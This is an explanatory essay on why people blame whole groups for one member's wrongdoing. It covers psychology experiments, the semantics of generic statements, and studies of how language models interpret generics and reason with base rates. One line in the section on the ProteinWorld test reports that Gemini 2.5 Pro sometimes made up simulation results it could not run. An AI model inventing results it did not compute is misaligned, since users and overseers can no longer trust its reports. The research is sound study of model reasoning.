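How far people should generalize from one case depends on how much the members of the group vary. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, found that people understand this. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring an unknown island and told them about one, three or twenty examples of things found there. After hearing that a single member of a tribe had brown skin, or that a single sample of a new element conducted electricity, students most often guessed that 100% of the others would be the same. They gave lower estimates for obesity, which varies more within a group, even after hearing about twenty obese tribesmen.

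The students' explanations show that they were relying on beliefs about how much a group's members vary. Those who cited the tribe's uniformity estimated that 79% of its men were obese, while those who mentioned variation among people estimated 53%. Very few students were in the first group, but the same difference appeared for every question.

Condemning a whole religion for one man's crime makes sense only to someone who thinks its members all have much the same moral character. People are more likely to think this about groups they don't belong to. George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers videos of a student making a trivial choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked how 100 others at that student's university had chosen. The students generalized more from one person's choice when that person attended the other university.

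Nisbett and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 students at the University of Michigan and found a difference of similar size, although it was only marginally significant with the smaller sample. They also asked some students to first list the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university in question. This short exercise made participants generalize more, mainly about their own university, because it drew attention to what its students had in common and weakened the insiders' sense that the group is varied. None of the choices was moral, so these results support the mechanism but don't test moral judgments.

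Psychologists have linked collective blame to "entitativity", the degree to which a group seems to be a single unit. *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Falk, 2018) reports a survey of 193 non-Muslim Americans in the weeks after the November 2015 attacks in Paris, which killed 130 people. Participants rated how responsible Muslims in general were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (very much). The average was about 36, but answers varied widely (the standard deviation was about 35). People who blamed Muslims more also scored higher on prejudice (a correlation of 0.73) and gave more support to policies such as a ban on new mosques (0.68). These correlations don't show whether blame leads to prejudice or the reverse.

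This directly measures how people judge a group, but not how common they think the wrongdoing is. An average of 36 does not mean that people thought 36% of Muslims had a part in the attacks. A respondent could know that the attackers were a tiny group and still choose 80 because they believe other Muslims should have stopped them. Correcting that person's estimate of how many Muslims are terrorists would not change their answer. Their mistake, if it is one, is treating well over a billion people as an organization that could have acted.

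Gervais's results suggest that people link particular groups with particular crimes. Only 10% of his participants made the error when the option was a Muslim serial killer, although that figure comes from just 30 people. A belief that Muslims commit every kind of crime is probably not what leads Americans to blame them for terrorism.

### Sound reasoning from a poor sample

These explanations all attribute the error to how people think or remember. Fiedler's *Beware of samples!* attributes much of it to the samples people start from, which overrepresent what is nearby, what stands out and what people happen to be looking for. Fiedler uses this account to explain illusory correlation and people's low opinion of groups other than their own.

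Bai, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Too Much From Too Little*, tested a similar idea in six experiments with 1,565 participants. They showed participants computer-generated faces that varied roughly in width, and told them how much money each pictured person had given away. Width and generosity were unrelated in the full set, but in some conditions the researchers chose the first few faces so that wider faces went with larger donations, or with smaller ones. Some participants then had to look at all the remaining faces, while others could stop whenever they felt ready. Finally, participants guessed how much new people would give.

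People learned a false rule from just three faces, and those who could choose when to stop did not look at enough faces to unlearn it. Nothing in the task was shocking, the groups were new to everyone, and the false rule could favour either kind of face. People can evidently judge a group too favourably or too harshly even without prejudice or vivid examples. The experiments were about faces and donations, so they are indirect evidence about moral condemnation.

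People often form judgments from fewer examples than they expect to need. In earlier work that Bai and colleagues describe, people thought they would need to see 16 paintings to decide whether they liked a style, but looked at three. When forming an impression of someone, people asked to see only seven or eight of 36 available traits, and they decided especially quickly when the first traits were negative or extreme. A shocking first example may therefore skew people's judgment partly because they stop looking after they see it.

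Bad experiences can also keep people from having better ones. Researchers call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and never goes near a stove again. Suppose 10% of a group's members treat strangers badly, and everyone judges the group by personal experience. One person in ten has a bad first meeting, avoids the group from then on and goes on believing that all its members are like that. The other nine keep meeting members and eventually learn the true figure. The average belief is

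0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%

which is almost double the truth. A false good impression is more likely to correct itself, because people who hold it keep coming back. That only works if further contact reveals the misconduct. A patient can visit the same hospital for years without learning that its managers cover up fatal mistakes.

Fiedler's account has trouble explaining the experiments in which people saw all the information. Rothbart's participants read about every member of the group, and Hamilton and Gifford's read every sentence. Fiedler can reply that people also draw samples from memory, and that people who know a case is atypical, as some of Hamill's readers did, cannot correct for it. The reply is reasonable, but it restates the availability and faulty-reasoning explanations in different terms. Fiedler's account differs most from those explanations when people see only part of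 a group and have not been told how it reached them, as with most news.

### When people do think statistically

The review *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* reports that people generally expect large samples to give more accurate estimates than small ones. Nisbett and colleagues proposed that whether people act on this intuition depends on how easily they can see what was sampled, how visible the role of chance is, and whether their culture treats the subject statistically.

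In a test of the role of chance, 157 students read a story about David, a high school senior choosing between two colleges. David's friends at a small liberal arts college liked it, and his friends at an Ivy League university had many complaints. David visited each college for a day and came away with the opposite impression. In one version of the story, he had listed the classes and activities he might see and picked some at random by dropping a pencil on the list.

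| | No mention of chance | Random choice of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the university David liked | 74% | 56% |
| Gave a statistical reason | 35% | 56% |

When David used a pencil to pick his campus activities at random, students were reminded that one day is a small sample, and more of them trusted his friends' longer experience. But a random selection of activities is better evidence than whatever he happened to see, so the students gave less weight to a visit that deserved more. A reminder about chance can thus make people doubt good evidence as well as bad. When Nisbett and colleagues showed people both versions side by side, most who had a preference correctly judged the random visit to be better evidence.

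People are rarely reminded that chance and selection affect what they see of others' moral conduct. Nisbett and colleagues observe that sports fans readily accept that any professional football team can beat any other on a given Sunday. People don't usually say that any parishioner can be more generous than any other on a given day. Fans have watched hundreds of games and seen the ball bounce oddly, while most people have never seen a reporter decide which of a thousand priests to write about.

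### Reducing collective blame

If people blame a group because they overlook its diversity or the bias in their news, telling them about either should reduce the blame. Bruneau and colleagues were able to test this when they compared eight short videos that might reduce collective blame of Muslims. They randomly assigned 1,765 non-Muslim Americans to watch one of the eight, a ninth video hostile to Islam, or no video. Participants then rated how responsible Muslims in general were for the 2016 attack on Brussels Airport. The table gives the average ratings for six of the ten conditions.

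| Video | Average blame (0–100) |
|---|---|
| A critic attacks Islam as violent and backward | 40.1 |
| A talk on the diversity of Muslim communities | 30.9 |
| No video | 29.8 |
| A comedian criticizes biased coverage of Muslims | 28.0 |
| A researcher presents surveys in which Muslims view Americans favourably | 23.4 |
| An activist asks why people blame all Muslims, but not all Christians, for their extremists | 20.7 |

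Of the eight videos, only the activist's reduced blame by a statistically significant amount. The talk on diversity had no visible effect, and neither did the comedian's attack on selective coverage, which came closest to explaining selection bias. The survey data may have helped, but the effect was only marginally significant. Bruneau and colleagues warn against using the comparison to reject any theory, since the videos also differed in style and speaker. A talk about diversity might fail because it is dull, for example.

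The winning video's p-value was 0.008. With eight videos in the contest, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require a value below about 0.006, so the researchers repeated the test with new participants and found the effect again. They then built an interactive exercise around the same double standard, and it worked better than the video. In a preregistered study in Spain, Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola (2020) found that a similar exercise still had an effect after a year and worked best on people who valued consistency.

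The activist asks people to apply one standard to every group but gives no base rate. People could meet that standard by blaming all Christians as well as all Muslims. Most seem to have blamed Muslims less instead, which is reasonable for such a huge and unorganized population. An appeal to consistency could do harm, though, if it persuaded people to excuse an institution whose leaders had protected offenders.

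Arguments about double standards can also contain statistical mistakes. In its account of the Spanish study, The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that white men commit far more American mass shootings than Muslims do. But white men are also a far larger group, so the comparison doesn't show which group has the higher rate. The complaint about unequal blame doesn't depend on the rates, because blaming every white man for a mass shooting would be unfair even if white men had the higher one.

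### Replication

Many well-known psychology findings have failed to replicate. In a recent attempt to replicate 274 findings from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018, 55% produced a statistically significant result in the original direction. Gervais's experiments and the first study of collective blame date from those years. The Hamill, Rothbart and Hamilton experiments were done decades earlier, when psychologists seldom registered their plans in advance.

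For decades, social psychologists studied mostly American college students, an unusual sample, and assumed that the results held for people in general. Yeager and colleagues (2019), in *Moderation of classic social psychological effects by demographics*, tested seven famous effects, including five that involve mental shortcuts in social judgment, on random samples of American adults. They reported evidence that such effects extend to the wider population. Other researchers have found errors of representativeness among students in Ghana, Serbia and Belgium, and Gervais found in a small pilot study in India that participants made the same association between serial murder and atheism.

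Illusory correlation has the longest record of repeated tests, though researchers still argue about its cause. The double-standard exercise has had the same effect in several samples from two countries, though many of the same researchers were involved each time. The welfare experiment and Rothbart's crime estimates come closest to showing that people misjudge a group because of an extreme example, but neither seems to have a comparably large, preregistered replication.

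## Why do statements such as "sharks attack bathers" sound true, and how do models read them?

People rarely express their opinion of a group as a percentage. They say "politicians lie" or "nurses are kind". Linguists call a generalization like this, with no stated quantity, a generic. Some generics sound true even when very few members of the group fit them. Most people accept "sharks attack bathers", though hardly any sharks ever attack anyone. Some philosophers and psychologists think that prejudice against whole groups of people works the same way. Language models learn from text full of generics, so they may judge groups this way too.

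### Three kinds of generic

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argues that no single percentage determines whether a generic sounds true. She distinguishes generics about what most members of a group do from two kinds that people accept even when far fewer members fit the description.

| Kind | Example | Members it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Ravens are black | Nearly all |
| Characteristic | Ducks lay eggs | Fewer than half, since only adult females lay |
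| Striking-property | Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus | Under 1% |

A characteristic property is basic to a kind of thing, such as how an animal reproduces or feeds its young. A striking property is dangerous or appalling, so people would want to be warned about it. People don't always accept a general statement just because it is true of most of a group. Most books are paperbacks and about 80% of Canadians are right-handed, but people tend to reject "books are paperbacks" and "Canadians are right-handed".

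On Leslie's account, people accept a generic about a striking harm only if they also think the members of the group share a hidden nature that disposes them to do it. Psychologists call this belief essentialism. People assume that a shark that has never bitten anyone would do so given the chance, but they don't think this way about chairs. Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, gives the example of an office chair that exploded and killed someone. Nobody concludes from this that office chairs explode.

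Leslie uses this account to explain prejudice. She thinks people generalize quickly about danger because missing a real threat usually does more harm than a false alarm. Many people also think members of a religion, nationality or race share a nature, so one terrorist attack can lead them to accept "Muslims are terrorists". Leslie considers that sentence false because being a Muslim is a poor predictor of terrorism, but people who believe in a shared Muslim nature don't check whether it is a good one. Her examples include hostility to Algerians in 1920s France after a single incident, and hostility to Muslims after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

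As when deciding whether to condemn an institution, the harm a mistake would do can justify caution without changing the estimate of how common the danger is. A swimmer who stays out of the water after one shark attack misses only an afternoon at the beach, but when people shun a religion after one attack by a member, the false alarm harms its other members.

Leslie's account also fits her best-known example poorly. Saul points out that mosquitoes have no disposition to carry the West Nile virus "given half a chance", since they have to be exposed to it first.

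### Accepted on little evidence, taken to mean nearly all

Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman (2010) tested generics about invented animals, which nobody could have prior opinions about. In one task, participants learned what percentage of the animals had some property, such as purple feathers on "lorches", and judged whether "lorches have purple feathers" was true. In the other, they read only the generic and estimated what percentage of lorches had purple feathers.

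Many people accepted a generic statement about animals when only 10% or 30% of the animals had the property, but people who read the statement assumed that nearly all of them did. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) calls this an inferential asymmetry. On average, people accepted the statement when about 70% of the animals had the property, while those who read it estimated about 95%. The 70% is an average of all the percentages at which people accepted the statement, not the lowest percentage they would accept. Someone who accepted it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% would have an average of 50%, and someone who accepted it only at 50%, 70% and 90% would have an average of 70%.

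A true generic can therefore mislead a listener about how common a behavior is. Suppose a third of the police officers in a town accept free meals from shopkeepers. A resident who knows this tells a newcomer that "officers here take free meals", and the newcomer concludes that nearly all of them do, which is almost three times the true share. Praise can mislead in the same way. If the resident says that "officers here are honest" because two-thirds of them are, the newcomer may conclude that there is almost no corruption.

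Cimpian and colleagues also found that people accepted generics more readily when the property was dangerous or distinctive. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed in three preregistered experiments that danger matters, but concluded that earlier researchers may have overestimated its effect. In the first experiment of *Differences in the Evaluation of Generic Statements About Human and Non‐Human Categories*, adults were more willing to accept a generic about artifacts if the property was threatening, but threat made no such difference for categories of people. This result challenges Leslie's argument about prejudice, which depends on people generalizing about human groups as they do about sharks. Perhaps participants recognized the threatening sentences about people as prejudiced and were reluctant to accept them.

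Danger is also hard to separate from distinctiveness. Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, point out that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus more often than other animals do. People may accept the sentence for that reason, whereas Canadians are no more likely to be right-handed than anyone else. Robert van Rooij and Katrin Schulz proposed a formula that includes both factors, where f is the property, G the group and G′ the group it is compared with:

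Acceptability = Value(f) × [P(f | G) − P(f | G′)] / [1 − P(f | G′)]

Value(f) is 1 for a harmless property and higher for a dangerous one. For right-handed Canadians, the difference in the first bracket is zero, so the formula wouldn't count the sentence as true however high Value(f) was. If 1% of mosquitoes carry the virus and no other insects do, the difference is only 0.01, but a high enough Value(f) can make up for that.

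The difference can be tiny, however. If one country has 2 murderers per 100,000 people and its neighbour has 1, the rates differ by only 1 in 100,000, but a person sufficiently horrified by murder could still accept "they are murderers" of the first country's people. Although the countries do differ, that person would be badly wrong to think the sentence describes most of the population. Representativeness can mislead people in the same way.

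### Is the wording to blame?

Leslie recommends using fewer generics and labels for racial, ethnic and religious groups, so that fewer children grow up thinking that these groups have a fixed nature. Much of the evidence for this comes from experiments with a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, describes how Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and a colleague used the book in 2012. Some adults and young children read sentences such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", and others read "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees". Those who read the generics were more likely to think, for example, that an adopted Zarpie would take after its biological mother. In a related study, the researchers led parents to hold essentialist views of Zarpies, and these parents more than doubled the number of generics they used when talking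 to their children about them.

Saul doubts that generics deserve special blame. On Leslie's account, people jump from one horrific incident to a belief about the whole group, and the generic only expresses a belief they have already formed. Leslie also writes that many English explorers reported only individual incidents in Africa, and that these reports were enough to give readers very general beliefs about Africans.

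Sentences that aren't generics can do the same harm. A shopkeeper told Saul that "many Asian men are abusive to women", and that a friend had an Asian friend who abused his wife. Both statements may be true, but mentioning ethnicity implies that it is relevant, so the listener may infer that Asian men are especially abusive. Saul also notes that researchers had usually compared generics with sentences about a single individual, and such comparisons can't show that "many" or "most" would be safer.

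Elena Hoicka and colleagues tested this last point in 2021 and found that "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" and "most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" both led people to expect a new Zarpie to sleep in a tall tree. Neither sentence led people to think the habit was inborn. Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil (2019) found that generics mainly persuade people that a group's members have a lot in common. Only generics about biology, such as "men grow beards", led people to see the group as having an essence. Neufeld and colleagues accept that generics can encourage essentialism but conclude that a sentence's content and context matter as well as its grammar.

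Leslie and her colleagues have conceded part of this. According to Saul, *What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) accepts that "doctors wear scrubs" is harmless, and that avoiding generics would not be enough because people often remember other statements as generics. This fact about memory suggests both that changing the wording will achieve little, as Saul argues, and that generics are close to the form in which people store what they learn about groups, as Leslie argues.

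Saul's first objection is strongest when people have heard about the incident themselves. Someone who picks up a prejudice from friends or relatives may never hear about any incident, and then the generic itself serves as their evidence. A generic is also harder to refute than a sentence with "most". If only 30% of the officers in a town take free meals, "most officers take free meals" is false, but a speaker who says "officers take free meals" can reply that they never meant the majority.

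One alternative is the past tense, as in "two officers took bribes". *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that people judged research conclusions in the past tense to apply less widely than generic ones and to be more credible. Speakers may therefore be able to word claims more cautiously without losing trust, although the study concerned scientific findings and not moral judgments.

### Does a model read a generic as "all", "most" or "some"?

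Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, devised a way to find out which quantity a model treats as implied. They took a generic such as "tigers have stripes", put "all", "most" and "some" in front of it in turn, and measured how well the model predicted the words after the verb. Their measure, surprisal, is low when the model assigns those words a high probability:

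Surprisal = −(1/n) × Σ log P(word | all the words before it)

The sum covers the n words, or word fragments, after the verb. If "stripes" is more probable after "all tigers have" than after "most tigers have" or "some tigers have", the implied quantity is "all".

The researchers applied the method to generics from web pages and Reddit, using three Mistral models (Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B and Mixtral 8×22B). The implied quantity was "all" for about 40% of the generics, "most" for another 40% and "some" for about 18%. The method is noisy, though. When the researchers added "no quantity" as a fourth option and gave Mistral 7B no surrounding text, it picked that option for only 34% of the actual generics, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

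The stereotype test used 504 sentences and was run only on Mistral 7B, in its original version and a version trained to follow instructions. Some sentences described real groups, and others described invented ones, as in "craguils are murderers" or "flirels are smart". The most common implied quantity was "all" for negative stereotypes, even when the group was invented, and "most" for positive stereotypes.

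Putting "people who are" in front of the group's name lowered the most common quantity for negative stereotypes about real groups to "some", but for invented groups it remained "all". The instruction-trained version chose "some" more often and "all" less often than the original for real groups, but it still often chose "all" for invented ones. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues therefore doubt that this training removes bias toward unfamiliar groups. If they are right, a model might avoid harsh generalizations about Muslims or immigrants but still make them about a small sect or a new political movement described only in a user's prompt.

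As with the paired sentences about Italians, these probabilities don't show how common the model would say the trait is if asked. People who write "all of them are murderers" are often bigots or are quoting bigots, and a model that has learned to predict such text will assign a high probability to "murderers" after "all". The test is therefore indirect evidence of how the model judges groups.

The comparison between negative and positive stereotypes is also uneven. The positive sentences about real groups were mostly about food and customs, such as "Spaniards love gazpacho in the summer", while the negative ones included accusations of corruption and cheating. The invented groups allow a fairer comparison, but each set combined ten names with only twelve descriptions, so a few unusual phrases could have a large effect. A model also has no evidence for taking "flirels are generous" to mean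 that most flirels are generous, so "most" is not a neutral reading of praise.

Mistral 7B was released in 2023 and is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the leading models of 2026. The method is also hard to apply to many commercial models, because it requires the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which companies often don't release.

### Do added examples upset a model's generalizations?

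People normally still believe that birds fly after someone mentions penguins, which they couldn't do if they read the statement as "all birds fly." They expect a bird called Tweety to fly, but drop that expectation if they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before.

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested seven open models with 7 billion to somewhat over 13 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They used about 650 everyday generics and a second set of abstract ones, such as "birds have property P". In each conversation, the model had already agreed to a generic when the researchers gave it an exception ("penguins don't fly"), a supporting example ("owls fly") or an irrelevant statement. They then asked about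 the generic again.

Exceptions significantly reduced agreement in all seven models, and four stopped agreeing with the abstract generics altogether. Leidinger and colleagues describe this as similar to human reasoning, but that is hard to reconcile with their observation that people continue to accept generics despite exceptions. Rejecting an abstract generic is easier to defend, because a model given the exception that eagles lack property P has no other information about the property.

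The models' responses in the other two conditions are harder to justify. Supporting examples also reduced agreement in every model, and Mixtral's agreement with the abstract generics fell below 10%. Irrelevant statements reduced agreement with the everyday generics to below 50% in four models. Only OpenHermes stayed above 85% on both sets with irrelevant statements. The models may have treated the repeated question as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

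The researchers left out nationalities and demographic groups because of concerns about social bias, so the study bears only indirectly on moral judgments. It gives no evidence that models generalize from one example to a whole group, since every kind of example made them less likely to generalize. But it does show that a model's agreement can be unstable. If a model's judgment of the clergy changes after it reads about one criminal priest, the story's content may not be the reason, because an unrelated sentence might have had the same effect.

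### How often do models generalize about groups?

Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, looked at the language that models use when people ask them ordinary questions. They collected about 376,000 questions from 57 Reddit forums about seven countries and had three models answer each one: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, then judged whether each answer contained a generalization about a cultural group. The researchers built the judgment on three criteria:

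- The sentence names a group, for example by nationality.
- It has the grammatical form of a generalization. This can be a bare plural ("Koreans are …"), a singular that stands for the group ("a Korean is …" or "the Korean is …"), or a sentence with an adverb such as "always".
- It attributes a lasting characteristic to the group as a whole.

One such sentence was enough for the whole answer to count as generalizing, even if the answer also contained a disclaimer.

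Each of the three models generalized in at most about 15% of its answers. Ministral generalized most often, followed by Gemma and then Llama. That order held in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and topic that the researchers compared.

The true rates may be lower. Two people checked a sample of the judge's labels and agreed with 71% of the "generalizing" ones and at least 98% of the others. If the judge flagged 15% of a model's answers, about 11% or 12% of all that model's answers would contain a generalization. This correction is rough because the sample included only Llama's answers.

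The count covers nationalities, ethnicities and similar groups, so it reveals little about how models describe professions, institutions or humanity. It also includes praise and neutral remarks about customs, and many of the questions invited a general answer. The judge ignored statements with "some" or "many" because it treated them as hedged. It would therefore count "Koreans take off their shoes indoors" as a generalization, but not the shopkeeper's "many Asian men are abusive to women".

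## Can language models reason with base rates when they are given the numbers?

A model might misjudge a group because it can't combine a base rate with other evidence. That failure of arithmetic would need a different remedy from a failure of moral judgment. Recent models do this arithmetic well if they can work through the problem before answering. In one set of experiments, though, two older models gave very low moral ratings to a person who reasoned from a base rate. None of these tests involved judging a whole group, so they are only indirect evidence of how models make such judgments.

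### Results from older models

Early results were mixed. According to *CogBias*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found in 2024 that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave ten classic questions about beliefs to models of the same generation and found that the large ones reasoned much better. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus also gave mostly rational answers. However, these scores are weak evidence about base rates, because the question labelled "base rate neglect" actually tested the conjunction error, like the one about the atheist teacher.

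A model trained on many discussions of a famous puzzle such as the cab problem can give the answer, 41%, without working it out. Wording also affects the results. *CogBias* cites work in which both people and models neglected base rates less when the problem gave counts, such as 15 cabs in 100.

### A test with invented proteins

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented the subject matter of their test to avoid memorized answers. In their ProteinWorld task, a model must identify which of eight made-up classes a protein belongs to. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class, the exact probabilities linking the classes to experimental results, and the results so far. The model gives a probability for each class, chooses one of six experiments, receives the result and updates its probabilities. The researchers generated five such worlds and made each class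 the right answer once per world, for 40 runs of six experiments each.

They scored the answers by their distance from the correct posterior, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Distance = Σ p(h) × log [p(h) / q(h)]

Here p(h) is the correct probability of a hypothesis, q(h) is the model's probability, and the sum covers all the hypotheses. The distance is zero when the two match. In the cab problem, where the correct answer is 41% Green and 59% Blue, an answer of 50% Green scores about 0.015 and the common human answer of 80% scores about 0.36. By design, the largest penalties go to answers that rule out something still possible. An answer of 100% Green would score infinity, so the researchers replaced zeros with one in a million, which lowers the score to about 7.4.

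Five open models took the test without reasoning, so they had to state the probabilities immediately. All of them were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, and the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

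Letting three of the five models write out their reasoning before answering nearly eliminated the error. Their distance from the correct posterior stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal reasoner. The remaining mistakes were numerical slips. In a harder version, which has no exact formula for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and sometimes made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and its distance also fell to nearly zero.

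The score doesn't distinguish neglecting the prior from misreading the evidence, but a model that scores near zero has handled both correctly. Such a model could presumably work out the true share of thieves in a profession from a year of news reports, if it were told that thieves were 1,000 times as likely to make the news. ProteinWorld doesn't test whether a model would ask for such a factor if it were missing, because the prompt contains everything needed.

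Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. The game tested whether a model's probabilities agreed with its own estimates of how likely each animal was to produce each answer. It did not test for base-rate neglect, because every candidate animal started out equally probable. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

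The models were much less consistent between conversations than within one. The researchers asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and looked for contradictions, such as a 60% chance that something will happen and a 50% chance that it won't, which add up to 110%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, they found contradictions in more than half of the 30 sets of answers for almost every model and type of contradiction. Within a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A model's estimate of how many priests commit crimes may therefore differ from the one it uses when someone asks about the clergy in another conversation.

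### The doctor and the nurse

Using a base rate correctly can sound prejudiced when the problem is about people. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) studied this by repeating, on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, five experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people.

In one scenario, a man and a woman work at the same hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated the probability that each was the doctor. They then learned that the man, or in other cases the woman, had performed surgery, and estimated again. About two-thirds of American doctors are men, and performing surgery doesn't quite prove that someone is a doctor, because nurses can perform minor operations such as removing skin cancers. The man should therefore get a higher probability than the woman given the same evidence.

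The 294 people in this experiment also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, so Cao and colleagues could calculate the answer that each person's own figures implied. For the man, the implied average was 87.7% and the average answer was 86.4%. For the woman, the averages were 72.2% and 78.0%. People used the base rate far better than in the lawyer and engineer study, perhaps because they had supplied it themselves.

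Vitali and Banaji put the same questions to each model in 420 separate conversations. Before the surgery came up, the median probability that the man was the doctor was 73% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude, compared with 70% for people. After it came up, the median probability that the person who operated was the doctor was 95% for GPT-4o and 100% for Claude. They conclude that the models reasoned about as well as people.

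This is a weak test of whether the models can use a base rate, however. Claude answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery in all 420 conversations, and GPT-4o did so in 99.3% of them, compared with about 35% of people. If no nurse ever operates, anyone who operates must be the doctor:

If P(surgery | nurse) = 0, then P(doctor | surgery) = 100%

The base rate then makes no difference, so a model that ignored it would still get the right answer. Both models came close to 100%, averaging between 95% and 99% for both the man and the woman.

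The order of the questions also changed the answers. When the conversation began with the question about the man and the woman, Claude's median estimate of the probability that the man was the doctor was 50%, which ignores the base rate. When it began with the question about how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, the median was 71%. Claude's final answer was 100% in all 210 conversations that began with the surgery question, and its median final answer was 95% in the others. The order also affected people and GPT-4o, but less.

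### Rating a person who uses the base rate

Cao and colleagues told another 199 people that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then read about Person X, who had said the man was more likely to be a doctor, and rated how fair, just, accurate and intelligent this statement was. The average rating was 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. People were much less critical when Person X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters or construction workers.

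In the last experiment, 348 people did both tasks. They first estimated the probability that a man or a woman who had spoken to air traffic control was a pilot rather than a flight attendant. After some unrelated trivia questions, they rated Person X's statement about doctors. Even the people who gave Person X the lowest possible ratings had tended to think the man was more likely than the woman to be the pilot.

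Vitali and Banaji ran 840 conversations with each model for the combined experiment, and 210 with each model for each version of the statement in the other experiments. The table gives the average of the four ratings.

| Statement by Person X | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.28 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| Doctor, before a chance to share money | 2.49 | 2.76 | 1.01 |
| Doctor, after the pilot estimates | 3.29 | 2.15 | 1.01 |
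| Butcher | 3.48 | 2.85 | 1.06 |
| Firefighter | 3.54 | 2.50 | 2.39 |
| Construction worker | 3.82 | 3.58 | 1.54 |

In the combined experiment, people's median rating was 3 for fairness, justness and accuracy, and 4 for intelligence. GPT-4o's median was 2 on all four scales and Claude's was 1. Claude chose the lowest possible rating for both fairness and justness in all 840 of its conversations.

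Claude was harsher than people in every experiment, but GPT-4o was not. When the task was only to judge the doctor statement, GPT-4o's ratings did not differ significantly from people's on the main statistical test, and they were slightly kinder in the experiment with money. GPT-4o looks much harsher in the combined experiment mainly because people were kinder there. A smaller share of people (79%) also called the man and the woman equally likely to be doctors in that experiment. Cao and colleagues think the pilot questions had drawn people's attention to base rates. Those questions made little difference to GPT-4o's ratings and almost none to Claude's.

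The experiment with money tested whether disapproval affects behavior. Each of 402 people received 30 cents and could share it with Person X. They gave an average of 4 cents when Person X had said the man was more likely to be the doctor, and 10 cents when Person X had said the two were equally likely. Given the same choice with imaginary money, Claude always gave nothing in the first case and 15 cents in the second. GPT-4o gave an average of 14 or 15 cents in both cases, despite its low ratings.

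The models' ratings for the butcher, firefighter and construction worker also depended on whether the text mentioned the man or the woman first, but the order made no significant difference to people's ratings.

### Were the models inconsistent?

Vitali and Banaji call the result hypocrisy, because a model that had just given the man a higher probability of being the pilot then condemned Person X for similar reasoning. This charge fits the people better than the models. The table compares the average probabilities people and models gave in the pilot problem with the probabilities their own figures implied.

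| | Man: given | Man: implied | Woman: given | Woman: implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.7% | 94.0% | 67.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5% | 100.0% | 95.5% | 98.2% |

People had good reason to give the man a much higher probability based on their own figures, but GPT-4o did not. It nearly always answered that flight attendants never speak to air traffic control, so it should have given the man and the woman the same probability. Its gap of almost six points looks like base-rate intrusion, the error people made about the charity's invitations. About half of Claude's four-point gap has the same problem.

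Person X's statement about doctors was also false by the figures the models gave in the hospital problem. If no nurse performs surgery, the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, so a low accuracy rating is consistent with those figures. With more realistic figures, the statement is true by a small margin. If 25% of doctors and 0.1% of nurses perform surgery, and the man had a 70% chance of being the doctor beforehand, the probability of being a doctor is 99.8% for a man who performs surgery and 99.1% for a woman who does.

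A listener may reasonably wonder why anyone would point out such a small difference. Cao and colleagues suggest that people's disapproval could come from sound reasoning about a base rate, because a sexist and a statistician might both say what Person X said. Suppose 10% of people are sexists, 1% think like statisticians, both are equally likely to make the remark, and nobody else would make it. The odds are then 10 to 1 that the speaker is a sexist. Vitali and Banaji accept that a model might be making this inference, or matching the remark to a pattern of taboo claims about gender, but they reply that its rating still contradicts the estimate it has just given. That reply is weaker when the estimate doesn't follow from the model's own figures.

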